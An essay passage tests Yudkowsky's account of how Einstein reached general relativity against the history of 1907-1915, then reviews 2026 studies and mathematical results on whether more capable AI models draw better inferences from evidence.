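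Einstein had learned from the known laws of physics what such laws tend to look like. In probability terms, this gave him a prior that ruled out most conceivable laws of gravity before he considered any planet's orbit. Yudkowsky says Einstein used the orbit of Mercury only to check his answer, and reasoned for years "without making any mistakes that would have required further experimental evidence". Yudkowsky contrasts this with an imaginary Earth where physicists patch Newton's theory with one correction after another, and find the simple equations only after decades of extra measurements.

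Mercury's orbit had already confirmed general relativity when astronomers first tested it on new data in 1919, by photographing stars near the Sun during an eclipse. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares write that the eight-year wait for this test blocked no real progress. They call the rule that only new observations count a "crutch" for a civilisation prone to hindsight bias and cheating.

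### From 1907 to 1915

Mercury's closest point to the Sun, its perihelion, moves slowly around the Sun. The pull of the other planets explains about 530 arcseconds of this movement per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Astronomers had known since 1859 that the observed movement was larger than this, and by Einstein's time they put the excess at 45 arcseconds per century, give or take 5.

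Einstein began work on gravity in 1907. He first tried to fit it into special relativity directly, as Norton (2020) describes in *Einstein's Conflicting Heuristics*. In the resulting theory, a body's downward acceleration depended on its sideways speed, which contradicted what physicists had known since Galileo. He then assumed the equivalence principle, which says that everything in a uniformly accelerating room happens exactly as it would in a uniform gravitational field. In a letter to a friend that December, printed in the Collected Papers of Albert Einstein, he already hoped to explain the unexplained part of Mercury's motion.

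In 1912 Einstein published an equation for gravity and soon found that it violated the conservation of momentum. He corrected it reluctantly, because in the new version the equivalence principle held only for infinitely small regions. That summer he began working with Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician and former classmate. Their notes, known as the Zurich notebook, contain the equations that Einstein would publish as new on 4 November 1915, three weeks before the final ones, but the two men rejected them at the time. Straumann (2011), in *Einstein's 'Zürich Notebook' and his Journey to General Relativity*, writes that they missed the final theory "within a hair's breadth" and that Einstein's difficulties delayed it by about three years.

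Einstein later explained to his friend Michele Besso that he and Grossmann had thought the equations broke the conservation laws and did not reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. Janssen and Renn (2004), in *Untying the Knot*, trace the mistake to Einstein's use of coordinates. To compare the equations with Newton's, a physicist picks a convenient coordinate system and can pick another for the next problem. Einstein made one choice a permanent part of the theory, which restricted the equations so much that they no longer did what he wanted.

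In 1913 Einstein and Grossmann published a substitute, now called the *Entwurf* (German for "draft") theory, whose equations held only in some coordinate systems. That June, Einstein and Besso calculated how fast Mercury's orbit should turn under the theory. Janssen and Renn (2021), in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, report that their first answer was 1,821 arcseconds per century, more than three times the orbit's total motion. Einstein wrote "independently checked" next to it. They had used a mass for the Sun that was ten times too large, and because the formula squares that mass, their answer was a hundred times too large. The corrected figure was 18, less than half of what they needed. They looked for the remaining 25 or so in other effects, such as the Sun's rotation, but didn't find it.

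Einstein did not publish the 18-arcsecond result, and he kept the theory. A few weeks later, he used what historians call the hole argument to convince himself that equations valid in every coordinate system could not determine the gravitational field uniquely. The draft theory's main weakness was that its equations did not hold in every coordinate system, and this now seemed to him necessary.

His confidence lasted until September 1915, when he found that the theory failed for a slowly rotating coordinate system. He had wanted the outward force that people feel on a merry-go-round to count as a form of gravity, and his equations did not allow it. Einstein told the astronomer Erwin Freundlich that he doubted he could find the error himself, because his mind was in "the same old rut". In October he also found a mistake in his proof that only the draft equations would work.

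Four short papers followed in November, one a week. In the third, on 18 November, Einstein derived 43 arcseconds for Mercury, and in the fourth, on 25 November, he gave the final equations. David Hilbert, a mathematician working on the same problem, was amazed at how fast Einstein had calculated Mercury's motion. Einstein did not mention that he had done a very similar calculation with Besso two years before.

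### How he caught his mistakes

| Mistake | What exposed it | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity fitted directly into special relativity, 1907 | Bodies would not all fall at the same rate | Old data |
| First equation of 1912 | It violated conservation of momentum | Physical argument |
| A Sun ten times too heavy, 1913 | An absurd figure for Mercury | Old data, then arithmetic |
| Draft theory's treatment of rotation | A calculation in September 1915 | Mathematics |
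| Proof that only the draft equations would do | A second look in October 1915 | Mathematics |
| Draft theory's 18 arcseconds for Mercury | The observed 45 | Old data |
| Assumption in the second November paper that all matter is electromagnetic | Conservation of energy and momentum made it unnecessary | Physical argument |

Yudkowsky's sentence about mistakes is therefore true only if we read it narrowly. Einstein made many mistakes, but he corrected them without any new experiment. The claim that Mercury served only as a final check is wrong.

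A commenter on the essay objected in 2008 that Einstein took a long detour from 1913 to 1915, and that the wrong figure for Mercury was a main reason he turned back. Yudkowsky replied, "Correction accepted." But the objection probably overstates the role of the data. In a letter to the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld, published in the Collected Papers of Albert Einstein, Einstein did list the Mercury figure of 18 arcseconds among his three reasons for dropping the draft theory, along with its failure for rotation and the faulty proof. But he had known about the Mercury figure for more than two years, while the other two problems were new to him. Janssen and Renn think he was right not to give up in 1913, because something else might have accounted for the missing arcseconds, whereas if the theory had really predicted 1,800, that would have refuted it.

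Einstein had less excuse for missing the theory's problem with rotation. He checked for it in 1913, but made an error in the calculation and concluded that the theory passed. Besso warned him at the time, and he ignored the warning for two years.

One mistake went uncaught for longer. In 1911 Einstein predicted that the Sun would bend passing starlight by only about half the true amount. *Theory and Experiment in the Quantum-Relativity Revolution* (Brush, 2010) gives his prediction as 0.87 arcseconds and the correct value as 1.74. Freundlich went to Crimea to measure the effect at the eclipse of August 1914, but Germany declared war on Russia that month, and the Russians arrested the astronomers before they could observe anything. An accurate measurement would have contradicted the draft theory more than a year before Einstein abandoned it. We can't know how he would have reacted, but new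 data might well have helped him.

### Which principles did the work

Yudkowsky gives most of the credit to Einstein's conviction that acceleration, like speed, should be purely relative. Norton doubts that such convictions are a good guide, because they rest on judgments about how theories must be, and he writes that "such efforts are rarely successful". For example, Einstein believed that the other masses in the universe fully determine a body's inertia. In his final theory they do not, and he eventually gave the idea up.

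The final theory doesn't make all motion relative either. In an article for Physics Today (2015), Janssen and Renn compare its equations to maps. A navigator can always find a projection on which a given route between two cities is a straight line, but that doesn't make it the shortest route. Likewise, equations can hold in every coordinate system without making every state of motion equivalent. Einstein confused these two properties until late 1916, so when he reached the right theory he was partly wrong about why it was right.

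In Norton's account, duller requirements kept Einstein on course. The theory had to conserve energy and momentum and agree with Newton's where gravity is weak. When the equivalence principle conflicted with conservation in 1912 and 1913, he weakened the principle. These requirements also drew on a great deal of data, because Newton's law summarised more than two centuries of observations of the planets.

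This supports part of Yudkowsky's account, since Einstein did infer a new law from the pattern of old ones. He modelled his draft theory closely on electromagnetism, and much of the draft's mathematical framework survived into the final version. But the analogy also misled him, which shows that a prior learned from known laws can exclude the right answer along with wrong ones. In electrostatics the field is the slope of a potential, so he defined the gravitational field the same way. In November 1915 he called this "a fateful prejudice" and replaced the definition with a more complicated expression, which he told Sommerfeld was the key to the solution.

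### Can old data confirm a new theory?

The supplement's figure of eight years fits the time from Einstein's 1911 prediction to the eclipse of May 1919, when the final theory was only three and a half years old. For the first half of those eight years, a good eclipse measurement would have counted against Einstein.

The main point about old data is still sound, because the date of a measurement doesn't enter into the likelihood ratio. General relativity has no adjustable number that Einstein could have tuned to Mercury. Suppose a rival explanation, such as unseen matter near the Sun, was equally likely to produce any excess from 0 to 100 arcseconds. If the astronomers' margin of 5 is a standard error, the observed 45 is about seven times as probable under general relativity as under the rival, which is nearly three bits of evidence. The ratio against the draft theory is about two million,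 or 21 bits, if nothing else added to its 18 arcseconds.

The order of events can still matter indirectly, because a theorist who knows the answer may try many theories and publish only the one that fits. The same kind of selection made the small magnesium trials misleading. Einstein had tried at least one other theory on Mercury and said nothing about the result. But two attempts can at most double the chance of a lucky fit, which would weaken the evidence by one bit.

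Physicists mostly judged the matter this way. Brush (1999), in *Why was Relativity Accepted?*, studied what they wrote after the eclipse. In the first two or three years, most gave Mercury's orbit and the bending of light equal weight, and experts later came to regard Mercury as the stronger evidence. In the technical literature he examined from after 1923, Brush found only one physicist who explicitly gave the theory extra credit for predicting the bending in advance. It even helped that the Mercury anomaly was old, because theorists had spent half a century looking for another explanation and found nothing plausible. Critics of the eclipse result could still suggest new explanations, such as refraction in an extended solar atmosphere, and physicists took until about 1930 to rule these out.

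Some specialists took up Einstein's theory without waiting for the eclipse. Karl Schwarzschild sent Einstein an exact solution of the equations within about a month of the Mercury paper. Gunnar Nordström, who had a rival theory of gravity, turned to Einstein's in 1916, and Gustav Mie abandoned his own theory a year later, according to the Collected Papers of Albert Einstein's *Introduction to Volume 8*.

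The 1919 eclipse mattered more to other scientists than to Einstein. It forced physicists who had ignored or rejected general relativity to take it seriously, though many American astronomers made up their minds only after a second eclipse, whose results appeared in 1923. There was also reason to doubt the theory, because it predicted that gravity would slightly redden the Sun's light, and early measurements of this conflicted. Einstein himself wrote to Arthur Eddington, who had led the 1919 observations, that the theory would have to be abandoned if the effect did not exist. The supplement's claim that the theory was "clearly correct" before the eclipse is therefore too strong.

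### The reasoners who were wrong

In *Einstein's Speed*, Yudkowsky warns against copying Einstein too readily. People remember whoever reached the truth first, and that tends to be someone who reasoned from little evidence and was right. He reminds readers of the famous cases in which armchair reasoning failed, and advises them to collect every scrap of evidence unless experiments are very expensive or dangerous. He still thinks luck can't explain Einstein's success, because Einstein "won several times in a row".

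Repeated success is good evidence of skill, but failures should be counted too. Aristotle tried to work out physics largely by thought and got much of it wrong. In 1596 Johannes Kepler explained the distances between the planets by fitting the five regular solids between their spheres. The idea was elegant but false, and he later found the true shape of the orbits by working through Tycho Brahe's observations. Nordström's theory of gravity was mathematically respectable and compatible with special relativity, but it predicted that gravity would not bend light.

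Einstein's later career is the most telling example because it involves the same person. He spent roughly his last thirty years looking for a unified field theory that would combine gravity with electromagnetism, and never found one. By then he relied much more on mathematical elegance. In a 1933 lecture he said that "pure thought can grasp reality", and he often claimed that this approach had led him to general relativity. Janssen and Renn call this "selective amnesia" because his papers show that he had relied heavily on physical arguments. He had apparently drawn the wrong lesson from his success with general relativity. He may also have lacked the necessary facts, because physicists knew almost nothing about the two nuclear forces when he began.

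Yudkowsky guesses that one person in a million has enough raw intelligence to be a world-class genius, which would have been more than six thousand people in 2008. If he is right, discoveries like Einstein's are rare mainly because of factors other than intelligence, such as method, training, choice of problem or luck.

### The three years after the notebook

The history gives Yudkowsky's broader argument some support that his own version leaves out. By late 1912 Einstein had written down nearly the right equations and had all the observations he would eventually use. He then spent three years on faulty reasoning, so a more capable mind could have finished sooner with the same data. How much sooner is uncertain. Janssen and Renn argue that he built the final theory using the framework of his earlier draft theory, so the detour was partly necessary work, though a faster thinker could have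 done that in less time too.

This case shows that discovery doesn't always have to wait for new data. A single case can't show how often thought, rather than data, limits discovery, and Norton considers this one "quite unlike so many other discoveries in physics", where new measurements were crucial. His examples of those others include two that Einstein made in 1905. Special relativity came out of a century of experiments on electricity and magnetism, and the idea that light comes in separate packets came from recent measurements of heat radiation. A better test would give many reasoners the physics of 1912 and count how many found the right equations, which is only practical with AI systems.

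## Tests of AI systems: do more capable models infer better from evidence?

With AI, researchers can do something similar to enlarging a physicist's brain and testing her again. Most current AI systems are built on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of writing to predict the next piece of text. Developers often train the same design in several sizes. Researchers can run each size thousands of times, read the record of its steps, and give it problems whose answers aren't in any book.

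### Do larger models update more consistently?

A language model gives a probability to every possible continuation of a text, so researchers can read off its odds without asking how confident it is. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, used this to check whether models update by Bayes' rule. One of their examples is about a person's favourite author:

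1. For the prior odds, they compare the probabilities that the model gives to "William Shakespeare" and "Jane Austen" after the words "My favourite author is".
2. For the likelihood ratio, they name one author first, then the other, and compare how probable the model makes the statement that the person prefers reading social observers.
3. For the posterior odds, they put that statement first and compare the probabilities of the two names again.

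This gives two numbers for each case:

expected update = log likelihood ratio

observed update = log posterior odds − log prior odds

Suppose the model treats the statement as eight times as probable from an Austen reader. Its odds for Austen should then rise eightfold, which is an expected update of three bits. If they only double, the observed update is one bit.

The Bayesian coherence coefficient is the correlation between the two numbers across 6,460 such cases, on ten topics. It ignores the size of the updates, so a model whose updates were always a third as large as they should be would still get a perfect score of 1. Imran and colleagues therefore also report the slope, which is how much the observed update rises for each extra unit of expected update, and which should also be 1. The table shows the smaller and larger model from three of the five families they tested. Sizes are given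 in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

| Model family | Parameters (billions) | Coherence coefficient | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| GPT-2 | 1.6 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3 | 8.0 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.8 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

Across all the models, the coefficient had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of model size. It also rose with scores on four of six standard tests of ability.

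The squared coefficient is the share of the variation in a model's updates that its expected updates account for. It is 23 percent for the smallest GPT-2 and 55 percent for the largest Qwen. Much of the rest resembles inference noise because it has no consistent direction. It isn't strictly random, though, since the same text always produces the same probabilities.

The bias towards small updates shrinks more slowly. Every slope was below 0.5. That is close to the weight of 0.53 that Benjamin found people gave to evidence when they saw it one piece at a time. Qwen's slope rose by 0.09 while its size grew almost fivefold. At that rate, the slope would reach 1 after about 13 more doublings in size, at around 100 trillion parameters. This calculation only illustrates how shallow the trend is, because better training might remove the bias at any size. Imran and colleagues suspect that some of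 the shortfall comes from their wording, since the statements they used as evidence were much less probable than the names.

The coefficient measures coherence, not accuracy. The expected update is calculated from the model's own likelihoods, so a model with badly mistaken ideas about Jane Austen's readers could score perfectly. The models tested were also small and, unlike the products people use, had been trained only to predict text. An earlier study by Fluri and colleagues found no gain in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to the more capable GPT-4, but Imran and colleagues think that study's error-based measure may have penalised GPT-4 for being more confident.

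### What happens over a long interaction

A single update is an easier test than an investigation, where evidence keeps arriving. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studied three models with 20 to 70 billion parameters as they played games with hidden information. In one game, an opponent repeatedly chose between two actions with fixed probabilities. The model had to infer those probabilities from past rounds.

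The researchers asked each model for its estimate and also trained a simple formula to read an estimate from the model's internal activity. The internal estimate was more accurate than the stated one in four of five comparisons. A model can therefore extract more from evidence than its answers show, so a test that relies on stated probabilities may understate its ability.

But the internal estimates gave too much weight to the first and latest observations, even though every round is equally informative against an opponent with a fixed strategy. Over longer games, they also drifted away from what Bayes' rule requires. Models often failed to act on their estimates. Choosing the best action given the internal estimate would have improved the result in about 95 percent of games.

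These models are larger than any that Imran and colleagues tested, so greater size did not remove the problem. A research project can involve hundreds of observations, and a model that updates well on the first may still update badly on the hundredth.

### Agents that run their own experiments

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, uses tools to carry it out and sees the result. Software called a scaffold passes messages between the model and the tools. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains. Some tasks mostly required following a procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to work out something hidden, such as which ions were in a solution or how the resistors in a circuit were connected.

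The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120b. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step in the agents' written records, or traces, as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgment, an update or a commitment. It also marked which steps depended on which.

| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| Gathered a result and went on without using it | 68% |
| Never updated a belief | 71% |
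| Stated a hypothesis without designing a test of it | 53% |
| Revised a belief after evidence refuted it | 26% |
| Brought several independent tests to bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

The first figure, 68 percent, is the share of traces in which an agent ignored evidence at least once, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. The pattern was most common in the procedural tasks (82 percent), where there is less to infer, and least common in the tasks that required hypotheses (60 percent). An agent whose first hypothesis is right also has no need to revise it.

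The labels are somewhat uncertain because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was judging traces that included its own, and because a trace may leave out things that influenced the model, as the gap between internal and stated estimates suggests. The main results also compare the agents only with one another. Ríos-García and colleagues write that a human practitioner would adapt their reasoning to the task, but they give no equivalent percentages for people. The psychologists in McDiarmid's study also used less than half of the evidence from replications, so human traces might look worse than expected.

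Differences in the models' reasoning ability accounted for 41 percent of the variation in success that the researchers could explain, while the choice of scaffold accounted for 1.5 percent. Stronger models were more successful, recalled more relevant facts, carried out procedures more accurately, and produced more hypotheses and evidence. But they connected these steps in much the same way as weaker models did, and they were not noticeably better at revising a belief.

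Giving the agents the opening steps of a successful run and letting them continue did not help much either. One or two steps raised performance in a procedural task such as predicting material properties by machine learning. But when agents had to identify ions or molecules, they improved only if they received all but the last one or two steps.

### Newer models and explicit hypotheses

By late 2026 those three models were well behind the leading ones. Two later papers studied newer models, though with different measures. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) sorted the failures of Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, a small, fast model, on two sets of discovery problems. In about a quarter of the failures, the agent recognised that evidence conflicted with its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis. This is a share of failures, so it can't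 be compared directly with the shares of all traces above.

Stubbornness was a recurring fault, but other errors were more common. On altered laws of physics, the agent most often made claims that its own data did not support, sometimes by misreading or inventing results. On enzyme reactions, it most often considered too narrow a range of hypotheses.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSCM*, tested two models from the same developer, GPT-5.4 and the newer GPT-5.5, on simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws of motion. They ran each with an ordinary scaffold and with their own, which forces the agent to do the following:

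1. Keep several rival hypotheses, each written as a set of equations that say what affects what.
2. Choose the experiment on which the rivals' predictions differ most.
3. Record each prediction before seeing the result.
4. Describe what each hypothesis got wrong, and change as little of it as necessary.
5. Check the revised hypothesis against all earlier results, and discard it if it contradicts them.

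| Model and method | Success on a single attempt | Score for explanation | Experimental episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, ordinary | 2% | 40% | 1,045 |
| GPT-5.5, ordinary | 7% | 52% | 2,206 |
| GPT-5.4, explicit hypotheses | 38% | 65% | 736 |
| GPT-5.5, explicit hypotheses | 56% | 75% | 1,685 |

The newer model did better with either method, but it also used more than twice as many experiments. Some of its advantage may therefore have come from gathering more data rather than learning more from each result. The older model with explicit hypotheses easily beat the newer one without them, and it used a third as many experiments.

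Ríos-García and colleagues may have found that scaffolds hardly matter because they compared two general-purpose ones, neither of which makes an agent keep rival hypotheses and recheck them. Four other methods that Zhao and colleagues tried also brought little or no improvement, so the benefit apparently depends on what the scaffold requires the agent to do. The test was small, since the percentages imply only 11 worlds, and the inventors of the winning method ran it. Even so, much of these models' shortfall seems to come from how they investigate, and a later model could learn to follow the better procedure unprompted.

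### Five worlds with the wrong laws

An AI that "discovers" a known law may only have read about it. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, avoided this by inventing five virtual worlds for ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. The worlds covered chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each had about five laws, quite unlike those on Earth. The agency kept these laws secret so that they wouldn't enter future models' training data.

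An agent called Albert had three to six instruments and up to 24 hours in each world. It divided the work among several roles. One role proposed hypotheses and experiments, another chose which to pursue, and a third carried out the chosen experiment without changing the plan. Albert repeated this cycle until it decided it had found all the laws, or ran out of time.

GPT-5.5 found all five laws in the chemistry world and all but one in the causal world. Gemini 3.5 Flash found every causal law but only two of the chemical ones. In ecology, physics and genetics, neither found more than three of the five, and some laws were not found by any model tested. Scores had risen sharply across models released over the previous six months. But which of the two best models scored higher depended on the subject, so a single measure of capability only roughly predicts how well a model will infer in a new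 domain.

The scoring was generous. Only the best of each model's three attempts at each world counted. If a model had an independent, even chance of finding each of five laws, it would average 2.5 laws per attempt, but its best of three attempts would average 3.4. False laws also carried no penalty, so a model that submitted three correct laws and ten wrong ones would score the same as one that submitted only the three correct laws. A scientist would have to separate the correct laws from the wrong ones before using such a list. However, a partly correct law earned nothing.

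The results are still evidence against the claim that language models can only repeat or slightly vary what they have read, because the chemistry laws were not in any textbook and ordinary chemical intuition would have been misleading. However, each world had only a handful of laws, and its designers had in effect decided which quantities mattered by supplying a few instruments that measured them.

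In ARIA's second test, agents mixed 40 ingredients to make the best possible material and lost points for every experiment after the fifteenth. When they could write their own analysis programs, Gemini 3.1 made the best materials on average but ran about 159 experiments, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4. Letting GPT-5.4 keep general advice from earlier attempts cut its average to about 22 experiments. The two models differed mainly in search strategy, and Gemini 3.1's heavier calculations often ran out of time or memory.

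### Learning a new game as quickly as a person

Most of these tests measure whether an AI found the answer, not how its use of evidence compares with a person's. ARC-AGI-3 was designed to make that comparison. It consists of small interactive environments without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The score measures how efficiently a system solves them compared with people, so a system that needs long trial and error scores lower than one that learns from a few well-chosen actions.

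When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the leading AI models scored below 1 percent. That score applies only to models from early 2026.

A high score might not carry over to science, because many experiments take longer than an action in a game and give less definite results. The test also scores systems relative to people, so a perfect score can't show how far a system could exceed human efficiency.

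### Training a model on old physics

Rediscovery tests come closest to the experiment that the history of general relativity suggests. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, reports that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed one at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Developers would train a language model only on text written up to 1911, then see whether it could come up with general relativity.

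Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has tried a small version with a cutoff of 1900. One of his models has 3.3 billion parameters, according to its description, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*. He gave his model, Machina Mirabilis, descriptions of phenomena such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Once, it suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 idea that light comes in packets. But it mostly failed, and 张 reports that it tended to imitate the language of old physics without grasping how the phenomena were related.

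One good sentence among many bad ones is weak evidence of insight. If a model produces a hundred varied explanations and a reader who knows the answer picks the best, much of the insight came from the reader. The lucky theorist in Hanson's objection to Yudkowsky presents the same problem. A fairer test is whether the model can pick out the right idea itself and develop it into a theory, which this model apparently could not do.

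But we can infer little about more capable models from this failure, because Hla's model was tiny by current standards. Historical models are hard to make larger because there is a limited amount of text from before their cutoff dates. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens (word fragments) of English published before 1931. It was the largest historical model its makers knew of in April 2026. They estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as good as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Models with earlier cutoffs would have less text to learn from.

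Poor text quality is another handicap. Software that reads scanned pages makes so many errors that a model trained on its output reaches only about 30 percent of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Simple cleaning of the text raises that figure to about 70 percent. More advanced software makes fewer reading errors but sometimes inserts modern facts, which would spoil the test.

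Modern facts also get into the training data through misdated documents and later editors' notes. The 13-billion-parameter model contains information about the United Nations and the postwar division of Germany, despite its cutoff. Hla's standard 1900 model was also trained on some later text, so he made a separate version with stricter filtering. Results from these models are hard to interpret, because a model might succeed through leaked facts or fail because it is too weak. For now, the invented worlds are a better test of inference, although their laws are much simpler than Einstein's.

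### Can a language model make the leap?

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind thinks that the obstacle is more fundamental. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Induction finds general patterns in many examples, deduction works out what follows from given assumptions, and abduction proposes a new explanation for something surprising. His argument runs as follows:

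1. Language models are good at induction and increasingly good at deduction.
2. Induction could not have produced general relativity, because Newton's theory fitted nearly all the data. Astronomers could blame its one known failure, Mercury's orbit, on an unseen planet.
3. Deduction could not have produced it either, since deduction needs assumptions to start from.
4. Einstein got his key assumption, that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, by imagining what a person would feel while falling or inside an accelerating box.
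5. A language model has only text, with no physical experience to draw on, so it can't make this leap.

Zahavy grants that a current model could plausibly derive the theory if given Einstein's assumptions, and might even catch the error that delayed him. He thinks the solution is to give AI a simulated world in which it can act, for example by cutting a lift's cable to see what happens.

The historical part of the argument is partly right. Einstein did begin without a crisis in the data, and a reasoner that only wanted to improve predictions might have kept patching Newton's theory. But the data contained a stronger hint than step 2 suggests. Experiments had shown that a body's inertia and its response to gravity match to one part in a billion. If their ratio could have been anything between 0 and 2, a match that close would have a probability of about one in a billion. A theory that requires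 the match would therefore gain roughly 30 bits over one that leaves it to chance. A Newtonian could avoid this penalty by assuming that the two are equal, but a reasoner looking for simpler theories would want to remove that unexplained assumption.

Step 5 is the weakest because it rests on an account of how Einstein thought, not on a test. His use of physical imagination doesn't show that it was necessary. Text also contains many descriptions of falling, lifts and weight, and the agents in ARIA's worlds proposed correct laws for places they had never physically experienced.

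Zahavy cites one relevant experiment, by Keyon Vafa, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues, who trained a model on simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned to predict orbits, but Zahavy reports that the laws it implied differed from one system to the next and were all wrong. This shows that a model can predict well without understanding the cause, which the theorems about Solomonoff induction also allow. But the researchers built the model to predict orbits and didn't ask it to propose and compare theories, which an agent can do.

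Mullainathan thinks AI has become somewhat better at generating hypotheses. When an AI disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős in May 2026, Mullainathan called it real conceptual progress because the system had introduced small new abstractions and hadn't just searched by brute force. He added that the system, unlike Einstein, had combined ideas already in the literature.

*Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) agrees with Zahavy that something is missing. It sorts discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks, and gives AI examples of the first two but only a question mark for the third. However, it attributes the recent emphasis on prediction to practical choices and human incentives, such as rewards for accurate forecasts. If this is right, AI has not matched Einstein partly because of what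 people have asked it to do.

Hassabis's test wouldn't settle the argument with Zahavy. Einstein had the idea of equivalence in 1907 and published it well before the end of 1911, so a model trained on material up to the end of 1911 would already have it. The model would still have to find the right equations, which took Einstein four more years, but it would not have to make the leap that Zahavy considers impossible. A cutoff before 1907 would test Zahavy's claim better. Hla's cutoff was early enough, but his prompts included Einstein's thought experiment about a lift, which revealed much of the idea.

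### Which shortcomings shrink with capability

The tests suggest that greater capability helps with some of the four shortcomings more than others. Updates clearly become less scattered as models get larger, at least up to 15 billion parameters, and the bias towards small updates also shrinks, but slowly. Neither trend guarantees that an agent will give up a refuted hypothesis in the middle of a long investigation. Software that forces the agent to recheck its hypotheses has so far helped more with that than moving from one model to the next.

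Models have become better at generating hypotheses in worlds with a few simple laws, but nobody has yet fairly tested whether this improvement extends to ideas as unfamiliar as Einstein's. It is harder to judge whether they have also become better at choosing experiments, because GPT-5.5 used more experiments than its predecessor to get its better results, and in ARIA's materials test the number of experiments depended largely on each model's search strategy.

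## AI in working research: what came from thought alone and what needed new data

Controlled tests use questions whose answers are already known. In 2026, AI systems also answered questions that researchers had failed to answer for decades. The fields involved differ greatly in how much new data they need. If missing data is the main limit on discovery, AI should do best in fields that need no new data and worst in those where every answer requires an experiment. The results so far roughly fit this prediction, though missing data isn't the only possible explanation.

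### Three old problems in mathematics

Mathematicians don't have to wait for data from a telescope or a clinical trial, so when AI settles a problem that has been open for most of a century, the delay must have come from a shortage of ideas, techniques or effort.

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows barely faster than n, meaning that for any fixed ε above zero it eventually stays below n^(1+ε). OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its models had disproved this. For one fixed ε above zero, the model constructed arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), mathematicians had written many papers on the problem but made little progress. An OpenAI researcher ran the model, and two others checked the proof.

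Mullainathan called this result real conceptual progress. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the tools in the proof were not new, though their use on this problem seems to be. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told the magazine that AIs "can play for longer and in more treacherous waters" than people can. Several experts said that proving Erdős right would have been mathematically richer, because such proofs usually need entirely new insights.

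The Jacobian conjecture had been open for 87 years. It concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space around each point. Wherever the determinant isn't zero, the map can be reversed within a small region around that point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the whole map.

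In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a map in three dimensions that is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that he said Akhil Mathew had suggested the question and the AI system Claude Fable had done work that led to the answer. The paper also confirms the counterexample with proof-checking software. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the map is very quick to verify but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

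In *One Tiny Map*, Aragon describes telling another AI about the counterexample the next day. The AI rejected the result because people constantly claim to have solved famous problems. That was a sensible prior, but it hardly matters when an easy check can settle the question.

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the schoolbook method takes about n³ steps. How far that exponent could be lowered had been an open question since 1969, when Volker Strassen showed that two-by-two matrices need only seven multiplications instead of eight. *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication* (Faisal, 2026) describes how applying Strassen's trick repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix lowered the exponent from 3 to log₂ 7, or about 2.81. Later researchers lowered it to about 2.37, and many hoped it would eventually reach 2.

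An internal OpenAI model reached an exponent of 9/4 for matrix multiplication in October 2026. At that exponent, doubling the dimensions of very large matrices multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the schoolbook method. Amir Shpilka's *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4* (2026), published later that month, explains the method and gives an explicit algorithm. In November OpenAI released a 111-page proof that no method can do better. Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that proof-checking software has verified part of the proof.

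The first two results are counterexamples, which a system might find by trying many candidates. The November proof, however, has to rule out every faster method, including ones nobody has thought of.

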